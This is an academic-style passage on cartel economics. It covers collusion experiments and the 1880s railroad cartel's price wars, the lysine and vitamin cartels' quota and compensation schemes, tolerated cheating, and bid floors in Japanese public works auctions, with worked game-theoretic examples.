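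When players could chat freely before the game, collusion started high, fell until round 17, and then recovered, with 72 per cent choosing the high price in round 20. Every explicit threat in this group was to play low. Receiving one reduced the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than receiving any other kind of message. Players who sent such a threat were 40 percentage points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 percentage points less likely, though these two figures may only show that people who meant to comply talked differently. Cheating gained players an average of 23.5 points when they had exchanged none of these messages, but lost them 27.7 points when they had received or sent an explicit threat, or sent a promise. This is good evidence for the incentive condition, because people cheated less where the threat made cheating unprofitable.

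The group that could also talk between the periods colluded the most, and its collusion never declined, although in theory it should have done worst. Its players did forgive one another, much as the theory predicts. After one player had cheated, someone proposed high prices for the second period in 89 per cent of the conversations, and 64 per cent of those pairs then coordinated on them. Punishment became so weak that by rounds 15 and 16 a player who cheated gained 35 points on average.

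Cooper and Kühn think the players were afraid of being told off. The second chat let victims say what they thought, and 73 per cent did. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." The 56 players who never received such a message cheated on only 2 per cent of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49 per cent, and being scolded did not reform them. This explanation is an educated guess, because the players who supposedly feared a scolding never got one, so the experiment could not show how they would have reacted. But it fits the results of a follow-up experiment in which players could renegotiate only by choosing from a menu of messages, which left no room for insults. Renegotiation then did not change the amount of collusion.

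Anger is a convenient penalty for colluders because the victim loses nothing by expressing it and may even enjoy doing so. But it may work better on students than on executives. Cooper and Kühn compare business to poker, where most people who disapprove of lying are happy to bluff. They also suspect that a manager may care more about colleagues than about the feelings of someone at another firm.

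## The railroad cartel of the 1880s: punishing when cheating cannot be seen

In the models so far, each firm learns exactly what its rivals did the day before. Nobody cheats, so the firms never have to carry out their threats. But real cartels do fight price wars. An American railroad cartel, one of the most studied cartels, fought about ten in six years. Economists disagree about whether those wars were failures of the cartel or part of how it worked.

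### The Joint Executive Committee

In the 1880s the Midwest sent grain through Chicago to East Coast cities and on to Europe. Three large railroads could carry it east: the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. Ellison (2022), in a lecture on the cartel, points out that laying track cost a great deal while running another train cost little. If competition pushed the rate down to the cost of carrying the next load, a railroad could not recover the cost of its track, and many went bankrupt.

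The railroads therefore formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee. This was legal at the time, since Congress did not begin to regulate railroads until 1887 and did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890. The Committee set an official rate, gave each railroad a share of the traffic, and arranged for members that carried more than their share to settle up with those that carried less. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data*, every member knew how much each of the others had carried, because the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed the figures every week. Membership varied between three and five railroads as new lines entered and left.

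Albert Fink, a consultant who specialised in cartels, ran the scheme. He paid people to stand in Chicago and count the cars leaving the yards, each marked with its railroad's name. This made quantities easy to monitor, but a railroad could still secretly offer a shipper less than the official rate. The counters would notice only some extra cars, which might equally be there because many shippers wanted to send grain to Philadelphia that week.

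The official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds between 1880 and 1886, but it ranged from 12.5 to 40. Just before the first price war it was 35 cents, and the next week it was 16. Nothing could have halved the cost of moving grain in a week, and Ellison thinks the railroads were losing money when the rate fell to about 12 cents.

The railroads' main competitors were ships. Sending grain over the Great Lakes and down the Erie Canal took about three weeks, compared with three days by rail, but it was cheaper. Ships carried an estimated 95 per cent of the corn transported while the route was open. Ice closed it from about November to late April. This freeze has been useful to economists because it changed the demand for rail transport without any decision by the railroads.

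### Fighting wars that nobody deserves

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter described a cartel that has price wars even when no member cheats. Its members choose their own output and see only the market price, which depends on both their total output and chance. They collude until the price falls below a trigger level, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then collude again.

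Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition* (2022), reduce the idea to two price-setting firms, so the earlier example can illustrate it. The good costs €10, both firms charge €20, and each earns €50 on an ordinary day. But now, with probability α, no buyers turn up. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no buyers or its rival undercut it.

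The firms can't ignore days on which one of them sells nothing. If one firm would keep charging €20 however long it went without a sale, the other would undercut it every day. Suppose instead that any day without a sale for one of the firms triggers a price war, in which both price at cost for T days and then return to €20. This assumes that the firms always agree on when a war is due, as Nilssen states explicitly in *Strategic Competition*. The assumption is natural because a firm that undercuts its rival knows that the rival has sold nothing.

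Let V be what the arrangement is worth to a firm at the start of a collusive day. A war brings in no profit for T days, so at its start the arrangement is worth only $\delta^T V$. On a collusive day the firm earns $\pi^C$ and goes on colluding if buyers appear, and otherwise earns nothing and goes to war the next day:

$$V = (1-\alpha)(\pi^C+\delta V)+\alpha\,\delta^{T+1}V.$$

Undercutting makes no difference on a day without buyers, since the firm earns nothing and a war follows either way. On a day with buyers, the cheat earns almost $2\pi^C$ instead of $\pi^C$, but its rival sells nothing, so a war is certain. Cheating therefore gains $\pi^C$ and turns a future worth δV into one worth $\delta^{T+1}V$. A firm will comply if

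$$\delta\,(1-\delta^T)\,V \;\ge\; \pi^C.$$

Solving the first equation for V, substituting the result into the second and rearranging gives

$$2(1-\alpha)\delta+(2\alpha-1)\delta^{T+1}\;\ge\;1.$$

During the war itself neither firm can gain by deviating, as before, and nothing it does will shorten the war.

If buyers stay away one day in five (α = 0.2) and δ is 0.9, the left side is $1.44-0.6\times0.9^{T+1}$. A one-day war gives 0.954, which is too little, and a two-day war gives 1.003, just enough. With two-day wars, colluding is worth €298 to each firm. If the firms could see each other's prices, they would ignore the bad days and collusion would be worth €400 to each, so poor monitoring costs them about a quarter of its value. Although neither firm ever cheats, they collude for five days on average and then fight for two.

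The length of the price war now matters, although it didn't when firms could see everything. An endless war would also deter cheating, but the first day without buyers would start it, so colluding would be worth only €143. The firms do best with the shortest war that deters cheating. The table shows how quickly the cost rises as days without buyers become more common.

| Chance of a day without buyers | Lowest δ at which any war deters cheating | Shortest sufficient war at δ = 0.9 | Share of days spent at war | Value lost to wars |
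|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2 days | none | none |
| 10% | 0.56 | 2 days | 17% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.63 | 2 days | 29% | 25% |
| 30% | 0.71 | 4 days | 55% | 48% |
| 40% | 0.83 | 8 days | 76% | 67% |
| 50% | no δ is enough | – | – | – |

At 50 per cent, the firms can't collude no matter how patient they are. Price wars then start so often that making them longer does more to reduce the value of colluding than to deter cheating.

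When demand rises and falls but doesn't vanish, the firms have to choose how bad a result must be before they start a price war. A small amount of cheating will sometimes go unpunished. The firms also do better by charging slightly less than the monopoly price. A small cut from that price costs them almost no profit but makes cheating less tempting, so they can have fewer price wars.

Later theorists looked for arrangements that would sacrifice less profit. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) found that the best scheme treating all firms alike may need one trigger to start a price war and another to end it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that firms can often avoid price wars altogether by moving market share away from whichever firm appears to have cheated. The lysine and vitamin cartels did something similar with compensation. More information does not always help a cartel, because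 figures that would expose a cheat can also show a firm when cheating would be most profitable (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2018).

### Why a boom is a tempting time to cheat

In Green and Porter's model, price wars break out because of changes in demand that firms cannot see. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984; journal version 1986), Rotemberg and Saloner reached a different conclusion by assuming that every firm can see how strong demand is before setting a price. The temptation to cheat is then greatest in booms, because the gain from cheating is larger but the later penalty is not.

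Suppose that buyers take fifteen units on busy days and five on slow days, at any price up to €20, and that the two kinds of day are equally likely. At €20, a firm that cheats gains €75 on a busy day and €25 on a slow one. If the penalty is permanent competition, the firm loses an average of €50 a day from the next day on. With a δ of 0.55, that loss is worth about €61 today, which is enough to deter cheating on slow days but not on busy ones.

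The firms can sustain the agreement by charging less when business is good. If they charge €20 on slow days and about €15.24 on busy days, cheating on a busy day gains €39. The penalty is also smaller, because there is less profit to lose, but it still equals the €39 gain. At a δ of 0.5 the busy-day price drops to €13.33, and below 0.5 the firms can't collude at all. At 0.6 or above they can charge €20 every day.

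In this example, the cartel lowers its price in a boom just far enough to keep every firm from cheating. A customer might well call this a price war, but no firm is punishing another. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider a cartel that can only charge the monopoly price or compete. Its price falls to the competitive level when demand is high.

The result is strongest for firms that set prices and have constant costs. Rotemberg and Saloner give an example with firms that set quantities, in which higher demand makes cheating less tempting. They also assume that today's demand does not help predict tomorrow's. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) studied predictable cycles, where the direction of demand matters as well as its level. When demand is falling, a cartel has less future profit to lose, so it has to charge less than it could at the same level of demand when demand is rising.

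### Did the railroads really switch?

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether there were any price wars to explain, since rates might have moved only because costs and demand did. He used 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886, to estimate two equations together. In one, the amount of grain shipped depended on the rate and on whether the lakes were open. In the other, the rate depended on the amount shipped, which railroads were in the market, and whether the cartel was colluding that week.

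Porter used a variable from each equation to estimate the other. Ice on the lakes sent more grain to the railroads. Porter assumed that it did not change how they set their rates, so he could use it to estimate how rates respond to traffic. The start of a price war changed the rate but not how much grain people wanted to ship at a given rate, so he could use it to estimate how traffic responds to rates.

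Porter could identify the weeks of price war from trade press reports or infer them statistically. For the second method, he assumed that each week's rate came from one of two pricing equations, identical except for a constant, and looked for the pair that made the whole record most likely. He could then calculate the probability that the railroads had been colluding in each week.

Based on press reports of price wars, rates were about 46 per cent higher under collusion than in a war. When the periods of collusion and war were inferred instead, the difference was about 72 per cent, with rates averaging around 28 cents under collusion and 16 cents in a war. The inferred periods also explained 86 per cent of the variation in rates, compared with 32 per cent for the press reports, and about 28 per cent of the weeks were classified as war. Porter rejected the hypothesis that the railroads had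 behaved in the same way throughout.

That improvement in fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Porter used the rates themselves to decide which weeks were wars. Better support comes from an 1893 Senate report, which recorded the rate that all the railroads were supposed to charge. In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013), Mariuzzo and Walsh used the report to identify the weeks in which the Committee's rate had departed from that level. They counted 251 stable weeks, close to the 246 they got by repeating Porter's method and well above the 203 implied by the press. Their measure also followed Porter's closely over time. So Porter probably identified most or all of the wars.

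But a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also produce two kinds of pricing, so the pattern isn't evidence for Green and Porter's theory in particular.

### What started the wars

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, examined what caused the price wars. Porter had assumed that whether the cartel colluded in a given week did not depend on whether it had colluded the week before. Ellison let the chance of collusion next week depend on whether the cartel was colluding this week and on signs that somebody might have cheated. He also accounted for the tendency of strong or weak demand to last for several weeks.

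The price wars were long and unbroken. If the railroads were colluding one week, they had about a 97 per cent chance of colluding the next. If they were at war, they had only a 7 per cent chance of making peace the next week, which implies that the average war lasted about fourteen weeks.

The new estimates also explained why the cartel had not charged more. Porter had found that raising the rate by 1 per cent would reduce traffic by only 0.8 per cent, in which case the cartel could have earned more by raising its rate. Ellison put the loss of traffic at 1.8 per cent. On that estimate, if rates fell to cost during price wars, the collusive rate was close to the monopoly rate, at about 0.85 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly.

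The search for what triggered the price wars was less successful. In Green and Porter's model, a price war starts after bad news, but Fink's counters recorded quantities rather than prices. Because a secret discount would attract traffic, unusually heavy grain shipments, rather than light ones, would suggest cheating. Ellison found that wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high, but both effects were only marginally significant.

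The triggers Ellison found were also too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that cheated might gain 10 per cent in market share and earn a lot more money, while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Perhaps Fink was too reluctant to start wars, and the railroads took advantage of it. Or perhaps he watched for something that Ellison's variables captured only roughly, which would make the true trigger look weaker than it was. Errors in timing could have the same effect, because the data contain only official rates, and a war may have begun a week before the official rate fell. Eight to eleven wars are too few for more sophisticated statistics to settle the question.

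High traffic before a price war also fits the rival theory. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed out that Porter had found no sign that price wars followed unexpectedly weak demand, and argued that the worst ones came in years of strong demand. The table combines their figures with the press reports.

| Year | Weeks of war reported in the press | Porter's index of non-adherence (0 to 1) | Days lakes closed, April to December | US grain harvest (1885 = 100) |
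|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0 | 0.00 | 35 | 90 |
| 1881 | 37 | 0.44 | 69 | 68 |
| 1882 | 4 | 0.21 | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 5 | 0.00 | 58 | 87 |
| 1884 | 30 | 0.40 | 58 | 99 |
| 1885 | 40 | 0.67 | 61 | 100 |

The railroads carried the most grain in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the worst price wars. The wars themselves could have caused this, because low rates attract traffic. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore looked at lake closures and the size of the harvest, which the railroads could not influence. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed equally long in 1883 and 1884, but the harvest of 1883 was 12 per cent smaller, which might explain why that year was peaceful.

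I don't find this convincing as it stands, because the harvest of 1881 was much smaller still and did not prevent a war.

The timing is also awkward, because the wars of 1881 and 1884 both began around January, before that year's harvest and before anyone knew how long the ice would last. Rotemberg and Saloner speculate that the railroads could judge how long the ice would last from its thickness.

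Rotemberg and Saloner treated demand as strong in 1881 and 1885, but Mariuzzo and Walsh, in their earlier paper, treated it as weak. They attributed the cartel's breakdowns partly to unusually low lake rates, which would have drawn grain away from the railroads. Lake rates normally rose from July until the ice returned, as New York filled its grain stores for the winter. In those two years they did not, possibly because Europe was buying less.

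Mariuzzo and Walsh's 2013 paper points to the opposite kind of shock. They collected weekly corn prices in Chicago and New York, including prices for future delivery, and measured how much each week's New York price differed from what traders had expected. When corn was more expensive than expected, the cartel was more likely to be unstable the following week. A surprise of typical size (one standard deviation) raised the probability by about 3 percentage points at first and by about 15 in the long run. The predictable seasonal cycle, unusual market shares and the number of railroads had no significant effect on when price wars began.

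Mariuzzo and Walsh take this as support for Green and Porter. On their account, each railroad saw a boom in New York, noticed that it had not profited from it, and could not be sure what the others had been charging. But newspapers published corn prices, and an unexpected boom that everyone can see is what tempts firms to cheat in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. The absence of a seasonal effect counts only against price wars caused by predictable booms. Separating the two theories would require knowing what the railroads knew each week, which the surviving figures don't record.

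The same study has clearer evidence about the weeks without price wars. For a given volume of grain, the cartel's margin over cost was higher when demand was going to keep rising than when it was going to fall. Margins rose through the autumn rush to ship grain before the lakes froze and fell in late winter as the reopening of the lakes approached, even while shipments were increasing. Haltiwanger and Harrington's version of the incentive condition predicts this pattern. Ellison had found no seasonal pattern of this kind in pricing, but he did not have the grain-market data.

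Some of the fall in winter rates may have had nothing to do with punishment. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks until the lakes reopened helped explain rate cuts during the winter closure, as did unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads. *The JEC Revisited* offers another explanation, that heavy debts made the railroads less able to sustain an agreement. The express companies of the period, which were all creditors, had a cartel that never broke down, though they also differed from the railroads in other ways.

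Ellison also looked for secret discounts. If a railroad was charging less than the official rate, traffic would be higher than that rate could explain, so he tested whether the data contained a hidden set of such weeks. It probably did, though he calls the evidence only suggestive. In Green and Porter's model nobody cheats, and every price war is a response to bad luck. If these railroads did cheat, some of their price wars punished actual cheating, and Fink's threats did not always deter it.

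## The lysine and vitamin cartels: making cheaters pay compensation

Albert Fink's counters in Chicago could see how much grain each railroad carried but not what it charged. A century later, the makers of lysine and vitamins could not see one another's prices either. They sold mostly to other companies at privately negotiated prices, so a seller could give a discount that only the buyer knew about. The producers therefore agreed on how much each would sell, reported their sales to one another, and expected a firm that had sold too much to buy from firms that had sold too little.

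### Quotas, reports and year-end purchases

Lysine is an amino acid used in animal feed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) covers five producers: Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States, Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan, and Sewon and Cheil of South Korea. Ajinomoto, Kyowa and Sewon were already fixing prices in 1990. ADM finished its plant in June 1992, roughly doubling the world's capacity. It first sold at low prices to show the others how much a price war would cost them, and then joined the cartel.

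The quotas for 1994 gave Ajinomoto 84,000 tonnes, ADM 67,000 plus a share of any growth in the market, and Kyowa 46,000. Sewon was to get 34,000 or 37,000, depending on an audit of its rivals' past sales, and Cheil later accepted 17,000. Each firm reported its sales to Ajinomoto every month. At a meeting in March 1994, Terrance Wilson of ADM said that if he was assured of his 67,000 tonnes, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". ADM sold 68,334 tonnes that year, 2 per cent more than 67,000. When Sewon exceeded its quota in spring 1994, Ajinomoto told it to buy an amount equal to the excess from the other firms at the end of the year.

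The vitamin producers had a more elaborate system. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003) describes cartels in twelve products. The cartels in vitamins A and E lasted longest, from September 1989 to February 1999. Executives from Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc set them up at a two-day meeting in Zurich, where they froze market shares at about their 1988 levels. For vitamin A, Roche got 48 per cent of the world market, BASF 31 and Rhône-Poulenc 21. For vitamin E, the shares were 45.5, 28.5 and 16 per cent, with 10 per cent for the Japanese firm Eisai, which joined later.

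Every year, usually in August, the heads of marketing forecast the next year's demand and turned the percentages into tonnes for each country. They called this "the budget", and it worked much like a single company's budget. Lower-level managers spoke by telephone every week and exchanged sales figures every month. A firm that was selling too much had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them. Between 1990 and 1998 the average European price of vitamin A rose by 40 per cent and that of vitamin E by 67 per cent.

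Roche bought vitamin E from Rhône-Poulenc in 1996, and both Roche and BASF did so in 1997, to make up a shortfall in Rhône-Poulenc's sales that cheating had not caused. Rhône-Poulenc sold only for animal feed, and demand for vitamin E for human use was growing quickly, so it could not otherwise keep its 16 per cent of the whole market.

Some of the vitamin cartels were less formal. The vitamin B5 cartel had no compensation scheme. Roche let the Japanese producer Daiichi exceed its quota by up to about 2 per cent, and merely complained when the excess was larger. But compensation was common in other cartels. *How Do Cartels Operate?*, which reviews about 20 Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, describes cartels that monitored prices and, more importantly, sales, and that compensated members by buying from them.

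### Why a shared price war fails

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, show that threatening a price war whenever sales look suspicious, though simpler than requiring compensation, may not work at all. In their model, prices are secret, sales are known, buyers want a fixed total amount, and a small price cut wins only a little extra business. Under these conditions, a price war that hurts every member equally cannot sustain any price above the competitive one, however patient the firms are.

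Suppose two firms, A and B, sell to ten buyers who each want 200 kilos a month. Both charge $2 a kilo more than their costs, and outside suppliers prevent them from charging more. At equal prices each buyer is equally likely to choose either firm, so each firm sells 1,000 kilos in an average month and earns $2,000. If the two competed, their margin would fall to 50 cents and each would earn $500. Each cent by which one firm undercuts the other raises its chance of winning a given buyer by one percentage point.

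The two firms agree to compete forever if either wins more than 70 per cent of sales in any month, which means at least eight of the ten buyers. Luck alone will cause this in about 11 per cent of months. The table shows what happens if A secretly cuts its price, assuming a discount factor of 0.99 a month.

| A's price cut | Chance A exceeds 70% | Chance B exceeds 70% | Chance of a war | A's extra profit this month | Expected cost to A of the extra risk |
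|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 5.5% | 10.9% | – | – |
| 1 cent | 6.2% | 4.8% | 11.0% | $30 | $9 |
| 2 cents | 7.0% | 4.2% | 11.2% | $59 | $35 |
| 10 cents | 16.7% | 1.2% | 18.0% | $280 | $880 |

A one-cent price cut by A makes A more likely to sell a suspiciously large amount, but it makes B less likely to. These effects almost cancel out, so the chance of a price war barely changes. The threat of a price war deters a ten-cent cut but not a cut of one or two cents.

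A harsher war would not solve the problem. Halving a small price cut halves the profit from it but reduces the added risk of war to a quarter, so there is always some cut small enough to be worth making. B has the same reason to cut its price, and the argument applies at every price until the margin is down to 50 cents.

The theorem's result holds less strictly in practice because sellers don't usually change prices by fractions of a cent. If these two firms could change prices only in steps of five cents, the threat would deter even the smallest cut from $2. A five-cent cut would earn A an extra $145, but the added risk of a price war would cost it about $220.

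The theorem also depends on buyers being slow to switch. If every buyer moved to the cheaper firm for the smallest saving, any price cut would give the cheating firm the whole market, and the firms could start a price war whenever one firm made all the sales. With only two buyers, both would choose the same firm half the time by chance, and collusion would still be impossible. With three buyers, two firms could collude if their discount factor were at least 0.67, and with ten buyers it would need to be only slightly more than 0.5.

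Price wars might also work if buyers bought noticeably more when a firm cut its price. The firms could then watch total sales, much as Green and Porter's cartel watches the market price. But lysine and vitamins make up a tiny part of the cost of animal feed, so Harrington and Skrzypacz think it plausible that total sales hardly responded to price.

### Making the over-seller pay

Suppose instead that a firm must pay its rival $2 for every kilo it sells above its quota of 1,000. It can do this by buying that many kilos from the rival at the cartel price. If a kilo costs $3 to make and sells for $5, a firm that buys one from its rival instead of making it transfers $2 of profit to the rival.

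If A now cuts its price by ten cents, it can expect to earn $2,280 by selling 1,200 kilos at a margin of $1.90. But it owes B $400, leaving it $1,880, which is $120 less than it would earn by keeping to the agreement. A earns $1.90 on each extra kilo but owes B $2 for it. A one-cent cut also leaves A worse off, because there is no longer any offsetting effect. The payment depends on which firm sold too much, whereas the price war depended only on whether sales were uneven.

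In this example, a payment of $1.50 a kilo would be enough, because a firm that cuts its price also earns less on the kilos it would have sold anyway. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that the payment works like an additional cost of production. Firms competing under this extra cost charge a higher price, and here the extra $1.50 raises the margin from 50 cents to $2. In their model, patient firms can reach any price by making the payment large enough. Harrington and Skrzypacz warn against taking this literally, since buyers would eventually buy less.

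The firms don't need to know why sales were uneven. If A wins seven of the ten buyers by luck, it sells 1,400 kilos, earns $2,800 and pays B $800. B has earned $1,200 from its own sales, so both finish with $2,000. The payments insure each firm against bad luck, and the firms lose no profit to accidental price wars.

But the firm that sold too much must prefer paying to leaving the cartel. By the time the payment is due, it has already made its sales and would rather keep the money. The others can threaten to compete forever if it refuses, and this threat works better than the earlier one because they can see whether it has paid. Let D be the amount owed. The firm will pay if

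$$D \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^C-\pi^N).$$

A firm in the example can owe at most $2,000, if it wins all ten buyers. Leaving the cartel would reduce its profit from $2,000 to $500 in every later month, so it will pay if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Settling once a year could let the debt build up, which may be one reason the vitamin producers told a firm to slow its sales as soon as it got ahead.

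Sewon would not stay within the lysine quotas. In August 1994 it demanded 50,000 tonnes for the following year, while the others had in mind less than 40,000. ADM threatened to sell five times as much in Sewon's home market and to push the world price down to $1.30 a kilo. Sewon still insisted on its volume but agreed to keep reporting its sales and cooperating on prices. ADM could threaten a price war because Sewon was defying the others openly.

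### False sales reports

The scheme gives a firm a reason to under-report its sales. Roche said Takeda, a Japanese member of the vitamin B2 cartel, was hiding up to 20 per cent of what it sold. Takeda had agreed to sell no more than 420 tonnes. At a meeting in March 1995, its rivals pointed out that Japan's export statistics showed about 500 tonnes and that Takeda sold another 80 or so at home. Takeda's representatives replied that they were not in a position to comment on quantities. The company later said it couldn't reduce its sales, and Roche apparently ended the cartel that year.

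Outside auditors can make lying harder. ADM, which also belonged to the citric acid cartel, told the other lysine producers that Swiss accountants checked that cartel's sales figures. The lysine producers argued for months about whose accountants to use.

*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), a later paper by Harrington and Skrzypacz, drops the assumption that firms know each other's sales. It derives conditions under which firms will report their sales truthfully and then pay one another based on the reports. One way to discourage lying would be to start a price war when total reported sales are low. A firm that hid some of its sales would then owe less compensation but make a price war more likely.

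Not every member got the same information. Roche gave Eisai only the combined vitamin E sales of the three European producers, while Eisai gave Roche its own sales figures. This may have suited the Europeans, since sharing more information can hurt a cartel, as Sugaya and Wolitzky argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*.

In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open why cartels use sales quotas instead of giving each firm its own customers. With exclusive customers, a single sale to another firm's customer would prove that a firm had cheated. In the lysine cartel, Ajinomoto and Sewon proposed exclusive territories, but Harrington and Skrzypacz report that ADM pushed successfully for quotas. ADM was a newcomer that wanted to match Ajinomoto's worldwide sales within three years, and exclusive territories might have made that difficult.

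### Why cartels end

These arrangements address cheating, which is not the main danger to a cartel. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many empirical studies and found that cheating and poor monitoring only occasionally brought cartels down. Cartels most often collapsed because new competitors entered or because members disagreed about how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Many of the price wars they reviewed began as bargaining disputes of this kind.

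Cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year, many survived for five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. The successful ones preferred to invest in monitoring, through joint sales agencies or regular reports, because price wars are expensive. Their senior executives often set policy while lower-level managers dealt with daily problems, as at the vitamin producers. Levenstein and Suslow caution that their samples are not random, because prosecutors chose some of them and undetected cartels may have been different.

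Several of the same firms ran the various vitamin cartels in much the same way, yet the cartels ended very differently. Those in vitamins B1 and B6 and in folic acid all collapsed in 1994 under competition from cheap Chinese products. Roche estimated that Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1989 to about 48 per cent in 1993. Penalties on cartel members could not have prevented this growth by outsiders. The cartels in vitamins A, E and B5, where outsiders remained small, were still operating in early 1999 as American prosecutors were closing in.

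A cartel can try to buy off an outsider. When the American firm Coors had more vitamin B2 capacity than expected, Roche agreed to buy 115 tonnes from it in 1993, half of what it could produce. BASF then took 43 tonnes from Roche, so the two shared the burden roughly in proportion to their quotas. Coors later sold its plant to ADM, whose share of the European market rose from 2 to 9 per cent, mostly at Roche's expense. This happened while Takeda was overselling, so the end of the vitamin B2 cartel isn't clear evidence that cheating destroys cartels.

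### Cheating that nobody punishes

Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied the Sugar Institute, the trade association of the American sugar refiners. A refiner would secretly evade the price rules with a kickback or some other indirect discount. When the others found out, it apologised and stopped, and the Institute wrote a new rule against that particular trick, until somebody invented another. Bernheim and Madsen (2014) write in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* that the refiners tolerated this as long as the offender stopped once discovered, and that the cartel doesn't seem to have suffered much.

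Bernheim and Madsen think this is a serious problem for the standard theory. Under both the grim trigger and Green and Porter's model, nobody cheats, and rivals would be certain to punish anyone they caught. Actual cartel members cheat deliberately, get caught, and often face no punishment beyond a reprimand.

A survey of 22 Commission rulings from 2000 to 2005 classed nine cartels as having frequent disputes and deviations, and only six as running smoothly throughout. In the lysine cartel, Sewon accused Ajinomoto's European subsidiary of taking orders from big customers at the old price before announcing each agreed increase. Members of a cartel in nucleotides, which food makers use as flavour enhancers, complained about undercutting for years, and each time the cartel set a new price and urged everyone to respect it. The citric acid producers held special sessions about one member, Jungbunzlauer,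 but apparently never changed the agreement in response.

Sales staff who did not know about the cartel or would not obey it may have done some of this cheating. ADM warned Ajinomoto in 1993 that salespeople tend to be very competitive and need firm control. But poor control of sales staff doesn't explain discounts that managers chose to give.

Bernheim and Madsen argue that a cartel may do well to allow some cheating. In their model, each firm has a home market that it can serve more easily than its rivals, and a firm must spend money before it can bid for any customer. The firms are patient enough to sustain some collusion, but not patient enough to stay out of one another's markets at the monopoly price. In the usual theory, they would agree on a lower price. In this model, they keep the monopoly price as a goal and set a floor below it, either explicitly or tacitly. They retaliate severely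 against a firm that steals a customer at or below the floor, but don't punish one that does so at a higher price.

Suppose a firm earns a margin of $2 a kilo at the monopoly price and $1.60 at the floor price. In its home market, it can charge the floor price and be sure of keeping its customer, or charge the monopoly price and risk losing the customer to a rival. If rivals raid its market 20 per cent of the time, the monopoly price also earns it $1.60 a kilo on average, so it is willing to charge either. If rivals never raided, the firm would always charge the monopoly price, which would make a raid worth the expense. Raids would gain nothing if they were constant, because the firm would always charge the floor price. The only stable outcome is a mix of occasional raids and occasional defensive price cuts.

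If this is right, the incentive condition still holds, but it determines how high the price floor can be rather than whether anyone ever cuts prices. In the model, a cartel can raise prices considerably even though its members steal customers from one another. Unpunished discounts therefore don't prove that an agreement had no effect, although defendants in cartel cases often argue that they do. For the same reason, records of cheating are weak evidence of whether the threats worked, unless they show how low the price went.

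The vitamin producers set a kind of price floor by agreeing on a lowest price as well as a list price for many products. But in early 1993 the Japanese makers of folic acid were selling in Europe at 169 to 178 marks a kilo, below the agreed minimum of 195. Roche complained, as it did at every meeting, and the Japanese firms promised to try harder. Either the real floor was well below the official one, or these firms were getting away with cheating that even the more forgiving cartel in Bernheim and Madsen's model would have punished.

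## Japanese public works auctions: bidding rings and price floors

In public works auctions, the buyer sometimes sets a minimum price. This can weaken a cartel by limiting how far its members can cut prices to punish a member who cheats. Six Japanese cities introduced minimum prices between 2009 and 2014, which let economists test whether milder penalties make collusion harder.

A town that wants a road paved usually asks builders for sealed bids. The lowest bidder gets the contract at the price it bid, and the town rejects any bid above a ceiling (the reserve price). Bidders who collude, known as a bidding ring, choose one firm to win. That firm bids at or just below the ceiling, and the others bid higher. But any of the others can take the contract by bidding slightly less than the chosen firm.

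### What a stolen contract costs

A designated loser that complies earns nothing today, so by stealing the contract it gains the whole margin between the winning bid b and its cost c. If the ring then breaks up, the firm loses the difference between its average profit per auction in the ring and under competition. It will comply if

$$b-c \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^C-\pi^N).$$

Suppose two firms can each do any job for 80 million yen, and the ceiling is 100 million. Before each auction they draw lots, and the winner bids 100 million, so each firm earns an average of 10 million per auction. If the loser underbids the winner, it gains 20 million but gives up 10 million in every later auction, because both firms then bid 80 million and earn nothing. The ring therefore needs a δ of at least 2/3. The two price-setting firms in the first example needed only 0.5, because each already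 had half of the day's sales.

Now the town announces that it will reject bids below 90 million. If the firms compete, both bid 90 million and each wins half the time, earning 5 million on average. They can't make the penalty harsher, because nobody can undercut a firm that bids 90 million. Breaking up the ring now costs a firm only 5 million per auction, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

If δ is 0.75, the future loss from cheating was worth 30 million before the town set the floor, more than the 20 million a firm would gain by stealing the contract. With the floor, the loss is worth only 15 million, so the ring fails. Agreeing on a lower price doesn't help. At 95 million, stealing gains 15 million, but the future loss shrinks to 7.5 million. The town's ban on low bids therefore lowers the price from 100 million to 90 million.

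The same floor would be a mistake if the firms were already competing, because it would raise the price from 80 million to 90 million. It would have no effect on a ring with a δ above 0.8. The thresholds depend on how the members share the work.

| How the ring shares contracts | Lowest δ without a floor | Lowest δ with a floor of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Members draw lots | 0.67 | 0.80 |
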